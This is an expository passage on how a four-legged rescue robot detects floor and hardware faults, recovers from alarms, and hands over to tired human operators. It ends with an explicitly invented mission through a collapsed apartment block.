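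A robot that walks gently may learn little about the floor's friction until it needs more grip. When the 50 kg robot stands on four feet, each carries about 123 N. If one foot pushes sideways with 25 N and holds, the friction coefficient must be at least 25/123, or about 0.2, which is true of both wet plaster dust (0.3) and dry concrete (0.8). A 60 N push distinguishes them, because the foot slips at 37 N on the dust but holds up to 98 N on the concrete. The robot could test the floor on purpose before the stairs by pushing with one foot while the other three hold the body.

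Damage to the robot takes longer to identify. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) presents a program that finds which leg of a four-legged robot has failed by detecting unusual patterns in the robot's data. The program works offline, so it doesn't yet help during a mission. Wear gives more time because its symptoms build up gradually. Aljalbout and colleagues describe these symptoms as drifting performance and unexpected vibration.

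All of this requires the robot to make an error and survive it. A small slip gives the policy data for the next step, but a fall through the floor ends the mission. If a slab breaks without sagging first, its readings match those of a sound slab until it fails. If slabs fail independently, crossing five safely gives the robot no information about the sixth.

### Stopping, retracing and calling for help

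When a monitor raises an alarm, InFeR chooses the robot's next move using a heat map of the image areas that caused the alarm. If the problem is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise, it backs up by replaying its recent movements in reverse. If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and calls for help. Wang and colleagues compared this method with choosing recovery moves at random, again with 20 trials for each kind of failure.

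| Problem | Right response | Handled with heat map | Handled with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blacked out | Call for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Call for help | 95% | 75% |
| Clutter that a few moves can escape | Recover | 75% | 55% |
| Obstacle suddenly close | Recover | 85% | 55% |

The robot also completed a 300 m route through a plaza and a park without human help. However, half of the problems in the table end in a call to a person, which the rescue robot cannot make beyond 25 m.

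Replaying movements is also risky on rubble. If the feet slip by 10% over 5 m, the robot ends up half a metre from where it expects to be, which is enough to miss a doorway. The robot should instead use its map and sensors to retrace its path by position. A slab that held on the way in may also have cracked and could fail on the way out.

Stopping can do harm even when the robot isn't blocking stairs or a doorway. A weak slab may break only after holding the robot's weight for a while, so waiting there is worse than backing off immediately. A robot that stops beyond radio range may stay there until someone goes in to find it.

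One remedy is to have the robot record safe waiting places as it walks. A place qualifies if its floor has already held the robot's full weight and it is clear of stairs and doorways. After an alarm, the robot returns to the nearest such place before it waits or tries to call. The return can still fail if debris blocks the passage behind the robot, as happened to one of the CERBERUS robots.

### When the operator takes over

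An operator can help only if they have enough time to act and are fit to do so. Murphy reports in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* that human error causes more than half of robot failures in disasters and other non-routine work. Responders may sleep for only three hours at a time.

Murphy's team flew drones at the Kilauea volcano in 2018 and at one point worked for more than 24 hours. They had to fly one mapping flight three times because the drone didn't record images correctly, probably due to a set-up mistake. On another flight, a drone could only hover because an altitude limit from an earlier job was still in its settings. The pilots were proficient and had flown together before.

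These cases show how tired experts make mistakes, but not how long a takeover takes. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to notice an alarm, understand a dusty image taken from knee height, and choose a command. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers 4 m in that time. If it is falling, even the 1.2 s of warning that Prabhakaran and colleagues achieved in simulation would be far too short. The robot therefore has to reach a safe place by itself before the operator decides whether it should continue.

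Murphy recommends rules about rest, a place to practise before the mission, and no new software during a deployment. During Hurricane Harvey, a mandatory update from a drone manufacturer introduced a dangerous bug. Murphy also cites experiments in which two responders sharing one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone.

### One mission through the apartment block

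The following mission is invented. The robot walks at 0.5 m/s, and two rested operators stand at the entrance.

At 9 m, plaster falls and dust blocks the depth camera's view. The monitor for unfamiliar images raises an alarm after three readings, and the robot steps back to its last safe waiting place. The dust settles within a minute, but the map still shows a wall where the dust was. An operator clears that part of the map by radio. Deeper in the building, the robot would have to clear the map itself, at the risk of erasing a real wall.

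At 14 m, debris has narrowed the first doorway. The safety filter finds no safe command and halts the robot between the posts, where it blocks the way out for ten seconds. The progress check then makes the robot reverse out, and an operator guides it through at a better angle.

At 20 m, a foot slips on wet plaster. The policy shortens the robot's steps almost at once, but it still has no information about friction on the stairs.

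At 25 m, the radio link fails. The team has replaced the usual stop routine with a rule that lets the robot continue only if no monitor has an active alarm and the battery has enough charge for the return. Otherwise, it goes back to where the link last worked. Both conditions hold, so it walks on. After that, the operators know only that it should be back within ten minutes.

At 38 m, a slab sags 2 cm under a front foot. The movement monitor detects this while most of the robot's weight is still on firm floor, and the robot steps back and finds a way around it. If the slab had snapped without sagging, neither the monitors nor the filter would have acted in time.

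At 47 m, debris blocks a doorway behind the robot. It tries to retrace its path, can't get through, and moves to a clear spot to wait. When the ten minutes are up, the operators can't tell whether it is waiting there or has fallen through a floor.
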